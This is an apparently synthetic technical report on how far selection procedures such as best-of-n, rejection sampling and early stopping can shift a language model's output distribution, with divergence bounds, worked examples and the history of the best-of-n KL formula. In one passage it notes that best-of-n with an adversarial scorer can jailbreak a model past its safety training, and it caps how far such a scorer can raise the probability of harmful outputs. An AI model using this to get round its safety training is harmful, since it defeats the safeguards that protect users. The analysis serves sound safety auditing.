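# Bounding how far selection moves a model's outputs: best-of-n, rejection sampling, repeated filtering and tree search

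## Base distributions, selection and divergence

A language model generates text by random sampling, so submitting one prompt 100 times can produce 100 different answers. In best-of-n sampling, here with n = 100, a developer rates every answer with a scorer, such as a second model trained on human preferences or a program that runs tests, and returns only the top-rated answer. Anthropic used a similar method for some of the benchmark results it published with its Claude 4 models in 2025. According to the fine print, reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, it sampled several sequences and kept the one that an internal scoring model rated best.

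Selection changes the distribution of answers the user sees without changing the model. Suppose the model gives a particular answer with probability 0.001, and the scorer rates that answer above all others. If we draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, the probability that the user sees this particular answer rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095, because the scorer selects it whenever it appears.

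Developers have reasons to want selection to move a model's outputs only a little. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, point out that outputs close to the model's own largely preserve its capabilities, and that a guarantee of closeness could help a compliance team that has already judged the original model safe. Scorers are also imperfect. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, describes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the true quality of outputs fell as optimisation against an imperfect scorer moved them further from the original model, an instance of Goodhart's law. For many procedures, one can bound this movement by examining how the procedure works, without computing the probability of any answer.

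### Measuring the movement

For a fixed prompt, the *base distribution* π gives the probability of each possible output before selection. A *selection procedure* draws outputs from π and returns one of them, and the returned output has distribution ρ. The *density ratio* of an output y is ρ(y)/π(y), so a ratio of 3 means selection has made y three times as likely.

Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with three possible outputs, A, B and C, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the procedure draws two outputs and keeps the better one, it returns A only when both draws are A, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. Both draws are B or worse with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so the procedure returns B with probability 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 and C with probability 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

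| Output | Base probability π | Probability after selection ρ | Density ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lowest score) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | −1.204 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| C (highest score) | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.642 |

The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the last column, weighted by how often the procedure returns each output:

$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \rho(y)\,\log\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

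Here the average log ratio is 0.09 × (−1.204) + 0.72 × 0.182 + 0.19 × 0.642, or about 0.145. A single log ratio can be negative, as A's is, but the average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One bit is log 2, or about 0.693 nats, so 0.145 nats is 0.145 / 0.693, or about 0.209 bits.

The *max-divergence* D is the log of the largest density ratio, here log 1.9, which is 0.642 nats or 0.926 bits. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the probability ratio for a set of outputs is at most the largest ratio among its members. Selection therefore makes no category of output more than e^D times as likely, however one defines the category.

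A bound on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against rare events than a bound on max-divergence. Suppose an output has base probability one in a million, and selection makes it a thousand times as likely while scaling all other outputs down evenly. The max-divergence is log 1000, about 6.9 nats. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because it averages the log probability ratio over the outputs the procedure returns, and this output is only one in a thousand of them.

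Both quantities belong to a family, the *Rényi divergences*, with an index α called the order:

$$D_\alpha(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\sum_y \rho(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

The formula is undefined at α = 1 and α = ∞, but its limits there are the KL divergence and the max-divergence. Higher orders put more weight on the largest ratios. At order 2 the toy example gives log(0.027 + 0.864 + 0.361) = log 1.252, or 0.225 nats, which lies between its KL divergence and its max-divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi divergence never decreases as the order goes up, so a cap on the max-divergence also caps the KL divergence. The reverse fails, as the one-in-a-million output shows. When ρ is π restricted to a set of outputs with probability p under π, which is what rejection sampling produces, the divergence is log(1/p) at every order. In privacy research, *An Information-Theoretic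 Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) restates differential privacy, a standard guarantee that one person's record hardly affects an algorithm's output, as a cap on the max-divergence.

Divergences are not symmetric, so the direction matters. This report measures them from the selected distribution to the base, with ρ in the numerator of the ratio and the average taken over selected outputs. A selection procedure can only return outputs that the base distribution can produce, so the denominator is never zero. In the opposite direction, the KL divergence is infinite if the procedure rules out even one output that the base model could give. The two directions give similar values in the toy example (0.145 and 0.188 nats), but the gap grows quickly with more draws. Mroueh bounds both directions for best-of-n, and at n = 100 the bounds are about 3.6 nats from selected to base and 94.4 nats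 from base to selected. The second bound is so large because the base model gives bad answers fairly often, but a bad answer is almost never the best of 100.

These definitions apply to one prompt at a time. Papers often report an average over many prompts, and a bound that holds for every prompt also holds for the average.

### Two rules for working with divergences

According to the *data processing inequality*, applying the same map to two random variables cannot increase the divergence between their distributions. In the toy example, recording only whether the output is C gives probabilities of 0.19 and 0.81 after selection, against 0.1 and 0.9 before, and lowers the KL divergence from 0.145 to 0.037 nats. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the inequality for every order, including max-divergence, and the map may be random. For example, deleting the hidden reasoning that some models write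 before they answer is a map, so any bound on the divergence of the full transcripts also covers the answers alone. The inequality does not apply if the maps differ between the two sides, such as when an editor rewrites only the selected outputs.

The *chain rule* splits the KL divergence of a pair (x, y) into a part for x and a part for y once x is known:

$$D_{KL}(\rho_{xy}\|\pi_{xy})=D_{KL}(\rho_x\|\pi_x)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[D_{KL}(\rho_{y|x}\|\pi_{y|x})\big]$$

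Both parts can be computed for the toy example. Let x be the answer to "is it C?", which contributes the 0.037 nats just computed. If the output is not C, it is A or B with probabilities 1/9 and 8/9 after selection, against 1/3 and 2/3 before, a divergence of 0.134 nats. This happens in 81% of selected outputs, so it adds 0.81 × 0.134 = 0.108 nats, and the sum is again 0.145. The second term averages over *selected* values of x, which is easy to get wrong.

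For text, x might be the first paragraph and y the rest, or the text can be split into single tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one after another. Max-divergence has no exact rule of this kind, but density ratios multiply along a sequence, so the sum of the largest log ratios at each step gives an upper bound.

### Why direct calculation is hard

With three outputs, the computation fits in a table. But a language model can produce infinitely many strings, and Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that we cannot expect to compute the sum in the KL divergence exactly for neural models.

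Selection adds a difficulty of its own, because the probability of a selected output depends on its competitors. Beirami and colleagues write the probability that best-of-n returns y as

$$\rho(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

where F(y) is the chance that a fresh draw from the base scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. (This assumes that no two outputs tie. For B in the toy example it gives 0.9² − 0.3².) When scores are spread continuously, so that no score has noticeable probability, the density ratio simplifies to n·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, the form that appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). Either way one needs F(y), and F(y) depends on how the scorer would have rated everything else the model might have written. Knowing π(y) to ten decimal places does not help with that.

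One can estimate F(y) by drawing more outputs and counting how many score no higher. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, and they call this estimate "one key difficulty" of their method. They found that a small number of extra draws worked well, and used 16 per prompt in a summarisation experiment with n = 8. They also warn that errors matter more as n grows. At n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile has a density ratio of 100 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37. Misjudging it as the 98th percentile gives a ratio of 13.5. Sixteen draws are too few to detect a difference of one percentage point, and the original 100 draws do not help because the kept answer ranks first among them by construction.

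Some generators do not supply π(y). Diffusion language models, which start from noise or a fully masked text and clean it up over many steps, have "intractable sequence-level likelihoods" (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*). *DiPOD* (2026) explains that a vast number of denoising paths can produce the same final text, and the text's probability is the sum over all of them. Models that reason before answering pose the same problem if one wants the probability of the answer alone, since many chains of reasoning can end in the same answer.

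In other cases the probabilities exist, but the provider withholds them. In mid-2025 Microsoft listed log probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosted. A later thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect for GPT-5 series models, though a forum post is weaker evidence than documentation.

If every log ratio is available but the infinite sum can't be computed, the usual fallback is to sample selected outputs and average their log ratios. Amini and colleagues explain that this estimate is right on average but has high variance and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. In the toy example, an estimate from a single selected output is negative 9% of the time. The log ratio there has a mean of 0.145 nats and a standard deviation of 0.46 nats, so getting the standard error down to a tenth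 of the mean takes about a thousand selected outputs, or two thousand draws.

Amini and colleagues reduce the variance by computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of the sampled texts. This works for comparing two models, but a selection procedure returns finished outputs and provides no next-token distributions.

Max-divergence is worse still for sampling. It depends on the single largest ratio, which may belong to an output that nobody has drawn yet.

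### Bounds from the structure of the procedure

A structural bound is a ceiling that holds whatever the outputs are, because it is derived from facts about the procedure, such as the number of draws, the fraction of draws that pass a filter, or the number of branches in a search. The simplest case is a rule that returns one of n independent draws, which has a max-divergence of at most log n. For the 100 answers in the example at the start, that is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits.

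To check such a number, an auditor needs to know that the system made 100 independent draws and returned one of them unaltered. The auditor does not need the model's probabilities, a sample of its outputs or any knowledge of the scorer. The ceiling of log n is the same for an adversarial scorer as for a benign one. Beirami and colleagues observe that best-of-n with an adversarial score is an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get it past its safety training.

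Structural bounds are loose in places for the same reason. In the toy example with 100 draws, the bound allows the probability of C to rise a hundredfold, but C starts at 0.1 and cannot rise more than tenfold. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier bound for soft best-of-n, a variant that picks randomly among the n candidates, favoring high scores. The earlier bound uses only the range of the scores and the number of draws, not how the high-scoring answers are distributed under the base model, so it can be well above the true divergence. The paper's alternative is tighter, but it requires an estimate from sampled scores, which must be redone whenever the prompt or the scorer changes.

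## Counting draws: a bound for any rule that returns one of its samples

Suppose a procedure makes n draws from the base distribution and returns one of them. Choose any set A of outputs, such as all answers that contain working exploit code. The procedure can return a member of A only if at least one draw landed in A. Each draw lands there with probability π(A), and the probability that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With X₁, …, Xₙ for the draws and ρ for the distribution of the returned output,

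$$\rho(A)\;\le\;\Pr(X_1\in A\ \text{or}\ \dots\ \text{or}\ X_n\in A)\;\le\;n\,\pi(A)$$

The set may contain just one output, so no density ratio exceeds n. The max-divergence is therefore at most log n, and so is the KL divergence.

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove the same inequality in a form that makes the slack visible. If J is the position of the returned draw, then

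$$\rho(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(X_i\in A,\ J=i)=\pi(A)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(J=i\mid X_i\in A)$$

Each of the n conditional probabilities is at most 1. They all equal 1 only if the rule returns every draw that lands in A, which is impossible when two or more do, because the rule returns only one draw. This seldom happens when the outputs in A are rare, so the bound is then nearly exact. For example, the answer that best-of-100 raised from probability 0.001 to 0.095 had a bound of 0.1.

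The proof uses no property of the score. Block and Polyanskiy let J depend on the draws in any way, so the scorer may compare candidates with one another, toss coins, or be designed by an attacker who knows π exactly and wants the worst output returned. Such an attacker can multiply the probability of a bad output by at most n. The proof does require n to include every draw that the rule could have returned, so if an operator throws away a disappointing batch and samples another, both batches count.

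### Rules that spread their choice

Some procedures pick at random among several good candidates, and for these the bound improves. Take a rule that ranks n draws and returns one of the top k, each with probability 1/k. Once the draws are fixed, the probability of returning a member of A is 1/k times the number of top-k draws in A. That number is at most the count of all draws in A, which averages n·π(A), so

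$$\rho(A)\;\le\;\frac{n}{k}\,\pi(A)$$

and the max-divergence is at most log(n/k). Suppose a developer samples 100 answers per prompt and keeps the best 10 as training data. A random answer from the kept ten has a density ratio of at most 10, or 2.303 nats, where a single winner could reach 4.605. (With k/n fixed and n large, this rule approaches a quantilizer, a proposed agent design that acts at random from the top fraction of a base distribution.) At k = n the bound is zero, as it should be, because a uniform pick from all the draws involves no selection.

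The same argument covers any rule that never gives a single draw more than some probability q, and the density ratio is then at most nq. Soft best-of-n, for example, picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/β), where sᵢ is its score and β a temperature. If the scores span a range of width R, the most lopsided case has one candidate at the top of the range and the other n − 1 at the bottom. Working out the winner's probability there and multiplying by n gives a density ratio of at most

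$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-R/\beta}}$$

For n = 100 and R/β = 2 this is about 6.9, or 1.94 nats.

A less obvious case is Metropolis–Hastings, which approaches a target distribution through a sequence of accept-or-reject moves. In the independence version, every proposal is a fresh draw from the base, and it replaces the current output with a probability that depends on how likely each is under the target. If the chain starts from a base draw and makes k further proposals, its final output is one of k + 1 base draws, so the max-divergence is at most log(k + 1) for any target and any acceptance rule. The bound becomes very loose for a long chain with a mild target, because it keeps growing with k while the chain converges to its target. It also fails if the proposals are edits of the current output, since an edited text is no longer a draw from the base.

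### Draws that depend on one another

The argument so far does not require the draws to be independent. It needs only that each draw, taken on its own, has distribution π, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. In practice, candidates are often dependent. A developer may coordinate the random seeds to make the candidates more varied, and the finished texts from one search tree can share their opening paragraphs.

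Dependent draws can also reach the full bound of log n. Suppose the score has a continuous distribution, and a sampler divides the base distribution π into n score bands of equal probability, draws one output from each band, and returns the one with the highest score. The returned output always comes from the top band, so its distribution ρ is π restricted to a set of probability 1/n. The density ratio ρ/π is n in that band and 0 elsewhere, so the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio over returned outputs, is exactly log n. For n = 10, this is 2.303 nats.

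This example satisfies the bound's assumption once the ten draws are shuffled, even though a draw from the third band alone does not have distribution π. After shuffling, the draw in each position is equally likely to come from any band, and an equal mixture of the ten bands is π. Shuffling doesn't change which output wins, so the bound applies to the original example, which meets it with equality for both KL divergence and max-divergence.

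Ten independent draws can't do this, because a sharper formula caps their KL divergence at log 10 − 0.9, or 1.403 nats. A developer who has deliberately spread out the candidates should therefore quote log n, since the smaller bound depends on independence.

### When the number of draws is random

Many systems stop sampling early, such as a coding tool that samples up to 100 programs but stops at the first one that passes the tests. The bound log 100 still holds, but it is much too loose if the tool usually stops after a few tries. Goc and Flamich (2024) prove in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* that the mean number of draws can replace n in the bound.

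Their Theorem III.1 concerns independent draws and a rule that returns the last one it looked at. Let T be the number of draws. The rule must decide whether to stop after draw i from the first i draws alone, without a look at later ones. Then

$$\rho(A)=\sum_{i\ge 1}\Pr(T=i,\ X_i\in A)\;\le\;\sum_{i\ge 1}\Pr(T\ge i,\ X_i\in A)=\sum_{i\ge 1}\Pr(T\ge i)\,\pi(A)=\pi(A)\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

The inequality holds because T = i implies T ≥ i. The next equality uses the stopping condition. The event T ≥ i means that the rule had not stopped by draw i − 1. The earlier draws determine this, so the event is independent of Xᵢ. The last step holds because the probabilities Pr(T ≥ i) sum to 𝔼[T]. Goc and Flamich then choose sets A whose ratio ρ(A)/π(A) comes arbitrarily close to the largest density ratio, which therefore cannot exceed 𝔼[T].

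An appendix extends the theorem to rules that stop and then return any earlier draw, such as "stop once the best score has not improved for five draws, and return the best". The proof barely changes, because the returned draw is always one the rule reached. If the coding tool averages 8 draws on some prompt, its max-divergence on that prompt is at most log 8, or 2.08 nats, even though a few requests use all 100.

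The average number of draws has to be taken for that prompt alone. A service that averages 8 draws over all its traffic may use 2 on easy prompts and 90 on hard ones, and the density ratio on the hard ones can approach 90. The log of the overall average does bound the max-divergence averaged over prompts, because the logarithm is concave and so the average of the logs is at most the log of the average.

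Discarded draws count towards T, and leaving them out can make the bound badly wrong. Suppose the base gives output a with probability 0.98 and outputs b and c with probability 0.01 each. A system collects two *distinct* candidates by drawing again whenever it sees a duplicate, and it returns b if b is one of them. The first draw is nearly always a, after which b and c are equally likely to be the second candidate. The system therefore returns b about half the time, a density ratio of about 50, although the log contains only two candidates. The system made 50.02 draws on average, nearly all of them repeats of a, so the inequality holds by a very small margin.

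The same accounting applies to a scheme that Phan and Khisti (2025) analyse in *Channel Simulation and Distributed Compression with Ensemble Rejection Sampling*. The scheme draws proposals in batches, picks one candidate from each batch, and then accepts or rejects the batch. As the batches grow, the probability of accepting one approaches 1, so with large batches the scheme usually stops at the first. Phan and Khisti measure running time in proposals, as batch size divided by acceptance probability, and the bound should use the same number. With batches of 10 and an acceptance probability of one half, that number is 20.

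Dependence between draws can break the bound when the stopping time is random. Suppose there are four equally likely outputs, numbered 1 to 4, and the second draw is always the next number after the first, with 1 following 4. Each draw on its own has the base distribution. A rule designed to return output 4 can draw again if the first draw is 3 and stop otherwise. It returns 4 half the time, a density ratio of 2, with only 1.25 draws on average. The fixed-n bound of 2 still holds, but the random-stopping bound fails because the first draw determines the second. Goc and Flamich's broader definition excludes this case without requiring full independence. It requires any further draw to have distribution π among the cases in which the rule continues to that draw, whereas here the second draw is always 4 in those cases.

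### The same inequality as a limit on speed

Goc and Flamich's bound comes from their work on channel simulation, a problem in data compression. A sender and a receiver share an endless list of random draws from a distribution P, and the goal is for the receiver to end up with a sample from another distribution Q. The sender goes through the list until some draw is acceptable, then transmits its position. They prove that the mean number of draws the sender must examine is at least the largest density ratio between Q and P.

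This is the same inequality as above, used to bound a different quantity. An auditor of a selection procedure knows how many draws it makes but not the distribution it produces, and uses the number of draws to bound that distribution. In compression, the target distribution is known in advance, and the question is how quickly any method can sample from it.

Compression research also shows that the inequality can't be improved. Standard rejection sampling accepts a draw y with probability r(y)/M, where r(y) = Q(y)/P(y) is the density ratio and M is a number at least as large as every such ratio. With the smallest valid M, the mean number of draws is exactly the largest density ratio. In *Greedy Poisson Rejection Sampling*, Flamich (2023) proves that a different algorithm, which also uses random arrival times, has the same mean.

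In the toy model with outputs A, B and C, best-of-2 gave density ratios of 0.3, 1.2 and 1.9. A rejection sampler can produce the same distribution by always accepting C, accepting B with probability 1.2/1.9 and accepting A with probability 0.3/1.9. It accepts each draw with probability 1/1.9, so it needs 1.9 draws on average, while best-of-2 always uses 2. No rule that returns one of its samples can produce this distribution with fewer than 1.9 draws on average. However, the rejection sampler requires the density ratios, while best-of-2 only requires a ranking of two outputs.

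### How many draws are enough to imitate a distribution

The counting argument rules out every distribution whose density ratio exceeds n somewhere, but it doesn't show whether n draws can reach all the others. Block and Polyanskiy study how close the distribution of the returned output can come to a target distribution q, given n independent draws from the base. They measure the error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set.

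When the density ratio q(y)/π(y) never exceeds M, rejection sampling settles the matter almost completely. Each draw passes with probability 1/M, and a draw that passes has exactly the distribution q. The probability that all n draws fail is

$$\left(1-\frac1M\right)^n\le e^{-n/M}$$

so M·log(1/δ) draws bring the error down to δ, whatever the rule returns after a failure. For M = 10 and an error of 0.01 that means 47 draws. Counting shows that an exact copy of such a target, if the ratio does reach 10, is out of reach with fewer than 10. Apart from the logarithmic factor, then, n draws can imitate any distribution that the log n ceiling permits. In particular, a scorer that knows the density ratios can make a model pass for a fine-tuned version of itself, if fine-tuning did not raise any output's probability by too large a factor. This is a good reason not to expect a much lower ceiling for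 an unknown scorer.

Often the largest ratio is enormous or infinite while some average of the ratios is modest. For these cases Block and Polyanskiy use *f-divergences*, which average a function of the density ratio over the base distribution:

$$D_f(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)\right]$$

Here f is convex and non-negative, with f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x − x + 1 gives the KL divergence. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the draws are independent and the divergence finite, and guarantees a rule with total variation error at most ε, for ε between 0 and 1, once n is at least 2 and

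$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\;\cdot\;(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{4\,D_f(q\,\|\,\pi)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The rule discards the part of the target where the density ratio exceeds a threshold and runs rejection sampling on the rest. Half the permitted error covers the discarded part, and the other half covers the risk that rejection sampling accepts no draw.

For KL divergence, the inverse of f′ is the exponential function, so the number of draws becomes very large. Imitating a target one nat from the base to within 0.1 takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ draws. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) greatly reduces this number by capping the large ratios, which Block and Polyanskiy discard. With nine tenths of the permitted error allotted to the cap, its formula gives about 310,000 draws. If the one nat is a Rényi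 divergence of order 2 instead, the formula gives 49. If it is a max-divergence, the largest ratio is e, and plain rejection sampling needs 7.

The counting argument explains why the gap between 7 and 310,000 is mostly real. Suppose an output has base probability 5 × 10⁻⁸ and target probability 0.1, and the target scales all other probabilities down by the same factor. The KL divergence is only 1.36 nats, but a million draws can raise that output's probability to at most 0.05, whatever the selection rule, so the error is at least 0.05. Block and Polyanskiy build their lower bounds from such pairs of distributions and show that in the worst case their formula is right up to constants and logarithmic factors. Under a mild growth condition on f, they also construct single pairs that stay hard for every large n. For KL divergence, the error on such a pair shrinks hardly faster than 1/log n, so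 halving it requires roughly squaring the number of draws.

The key condition in Theorem 3 is that f′ grows without limit. Total variation is an f-divergence, but its f′ is bounded, so a target can be close to the base in total variation and still put some probability on outputs that the base never produces. In that case, no number of draws can bring the error to zero.

If the number of draws may be random, the answer is exact. Flamich and Wells consider the excess of the target above a cap h,

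$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\max(q(y)/\pi(y)-h,\,0)\big]$$

and show that the smallest mean number of draws for an error of ε is the h at which this excess equals ε. For the toy model with ε = 0.05 the solution is h = 1.4, because only C, with base probability 0.1, has a ratio above that, and 0.1 × (1.9 − 1.4) = 0.05. So 1.4 draws on average are enough to come within 0.05 of best-of-2, compared with 1.9 for an exact copy.

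All these results count draws and leave out the computation needed to choose among them. Flamich and Wells point out that Block and Polyanskiy's rule needs exact values for the density ratio and the divergence. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general method exists for some compactly described targets, even with a permitted error of 1/12. A different sampler in their paper needs density ratios only up to a constant factor, which is usually all that is known when the target is the base reweighted by a score. In the one-nat example, its guarantee requires about 900 million draws.

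For language models, the largest ratio of target to base probability can become very large over a long output. If a target makes each token at most 1% more likely than the base does, the ratio over 1,000 tokens can still reach 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by choosing a target that takes fewer draws to imitate. Reweighting the base by an exponential of the score can produce exponentially large ratios, so the paper instead uses weights that rise linearly above a threshold. This limits the largest ratio to about the score range divided by a regularisation parameter. The algorithm accepts each of N draws with probability proportional to its weight, and returns one further draw if none is accepted. It sets the threshold from a separate batch that is never returned, so the answer is always one of N + 1 draws and its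 max-divergence is at most log(N + 1).

Huang and colleagues find the same exponential in their analysis of best-of-n. Compared with a target whose largest ratio is M, best-of-n has a shortfall in true reward with two terms. The first is proportional to e^(−n/M) and accounts for the chance that none of the n draws is as good as the target's output. The second grows with n because the scorer makes mistakes. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a bounded largest ratio is realistic for long outputs whose quality is not simply right or wrong. They measure the distance to the target by its excess above a cap, as in the formula above. They judge success by win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a fresh draw from the base, with ties counting half. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the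 optimal win rate, as long as the scorer ranks pairs of base outputs accurately.

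## The best-of-n formula and its derivation

When the n draws are independent, the KL divergence of best-of-n stays below log n. Its ceiling is

$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which for 100 draws is 3.615 nats instead of 4.605. The derivation is shortest for scores with a continuous distribution, where two draws never tie. In that case the two sides are equal.

### The derivation for continuous scores

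An output's *score quantile* u is the probability that a fresh draw from the base distribution scores lower. An output with u = 0.95 outscores 95% of such draws. The quantile of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, because a draw lands in the bottom 30% with probability 0.3, and likewise for every other percentage. Ranking candidates by quantile gives the same order as ranking them by score, so the winner is the draw with the highest u. The result therefore doesn't depend on the scale or shape of the score distribution, which is why the final formula contains only n.

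The winner's quantile is below u only if all n quantiles are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single base draw has density 1, so an output at quantile u has density ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of its log over selected outputs:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du$$

Integration by parts handles the last integral:

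$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du=\Big[u^n\log u\Big]_0^1-\int_0^1 u^{n}\cdot\frac1u\,du=0-\frac1n$$

Substituting −1/n gives log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | log n (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n (nats) | The same in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 1.403 | 2.024 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 3.615 | 5.216 |
| 1000 | 6.908 | 5.909 | 8.525 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n is (n−1)/n below log n because the winner sometimes falls outside the top 1/n of the base distribution. The score-band sampler in the previous section reached log n by returning only outputs from that top 1/n. With n = 100, all the draws miss the top 1% with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the system then returns a lower-scoring output. In general, the winner's log ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. The integral above shows that log u averages −1/n for the winner, so the average log ratio is (n−1)/n below log n,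 a gap of nearly one nat for large n. In KL terms, the best of 100 draws is as far from the base as a random pick from the top 2.7%.

Individual winners vary considerably around this average. The loss is exponentially distributed, so about one winner in twenty falls short of log n by three nats or more. For n = 100, such an output is at most about five times as likely under best-of-n as under the base distribution.

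### An upper bound mistaken for an equality

For several years, researchers used the formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n from any language model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) states in a footnote that one can calculate the divergence "analytically", and lists values from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 5.2 nats at n = 512. The paper compared best-of-n with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the model to score well. At equal average reward, human labelers judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, but the PPO model was farther from the starting model. The best-of-n candidates were sampled at temperature 0.7, which favors likely words, so the formula strictly measures the distance from that sharpened distribution, not from the model at temperature 1.

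Mroueh lists *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a model that answers questions using a web browser, among the papers that assumed the equality. Evaluators preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected ones 68% of the time. For n = 64, the formula gives a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the base distribution.

Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao discussed the formula in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post from April 2022. They described log n as the naive guess, since best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, and called the formula "the exact answer". They did attach a condition, that there be no point masses, meaning no single value with positive probability. A language model can't satisfy this, because every string it can write has positive probability. Hilton and Gao also used the formula in reverse. Their reinforcement learning runs typically reached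 about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to get that far. (For large n the formula is about log n − 1, so K nats take about e^(K+1) draws, and e¹¹ is 59,874.)

Later that year Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted true reward against the square root of the KL divergence, using the formula to calculate the divergence for best-of-n. They fitted a curve to data up to n = 1000, or about 6 nats, then tested it in an experiment up to n = 60,000. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines the divergence by the formula.

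In 2024 Beirami and colleagues showed, in a paper published at ICML in July 2025, that the equality is false in general and that the formula is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a score that is higher for 1. The best of n is 0 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability of 1 approaches certainty as n grows, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats. The formula gives 1.403 nats at n = 10 and grows without limit.

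The mistake overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base model, so Beirami and colleagues call the published trade-offs between reward and divergence conservative. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, and the correction can only widen that difference. The correction could matter more for the shape of their fitted curves, since an error that grew with n would bend them. The size of the error depends on whether individual outputs have noticeable probability.

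### The exact distribution over finitely many outputs

Beirami and colleagues assume that the model has finitely many possible outputs and that no two share a score. We can then line the outputs up from worst to best between 0 and 1, giving each a segment as long as its base probability. In the toy model from the first section, A occupies 0 to 0.3, B occupies 0.3 to 0.9 and C occupies 0.9 to 1. Sampling from the base model is equivalent to picking a uniform random point and returning the output whose segment contains it. Best-of-n is equivalent to picking n such points and returning the output whose segment contains the rightmost one.

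In the notation of the first section, the segment of output y begins at F⁻(y) and ends at F(y). The rightmost of n points lies below F(y) with probability F(y)ⁿ, and below the start of the segment with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Subtracting gives the formula quoted there:

$$\rho(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

The same picture proves the upper bound. At each point of the line the density ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹, as in the continuous case, but a whole segment produces the same output, so the output's ratio r(y) is the average over its segment. For n = 2 the ratio at a point is 2u. It rises from 0.6 to 1.8 across B's segment and averages 1.2, which is B's density ratio in the earlier table. Now write the divergence as an average over the base distribution:

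$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\log r(y)$$

The function x log x is convex, so applying it to an average gives at most the average of its values. Each output therefore contributes at most

$$\int_{F^-(y)}^{F(y)} n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du$$

The segments cover the whole line, so these integrals add up to the integral from 0 to 1 that gave the formula. In the toy model with n = 2, the integrals for A, B and C are −0.091, 0.162 and 0.122, which add up to 0.193. The true contributions are −0.108, 0.131 and 0.122, which add up to 0.145.

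### Mroueh's proof

Beirami and colleagues consider their two assumptions fairly unrestrictive. Mroueh objects that the assumption of unique scores is strong and usually fails in practice. Mroueh's proof needs neither assumption and applies the data processing inequality twice.

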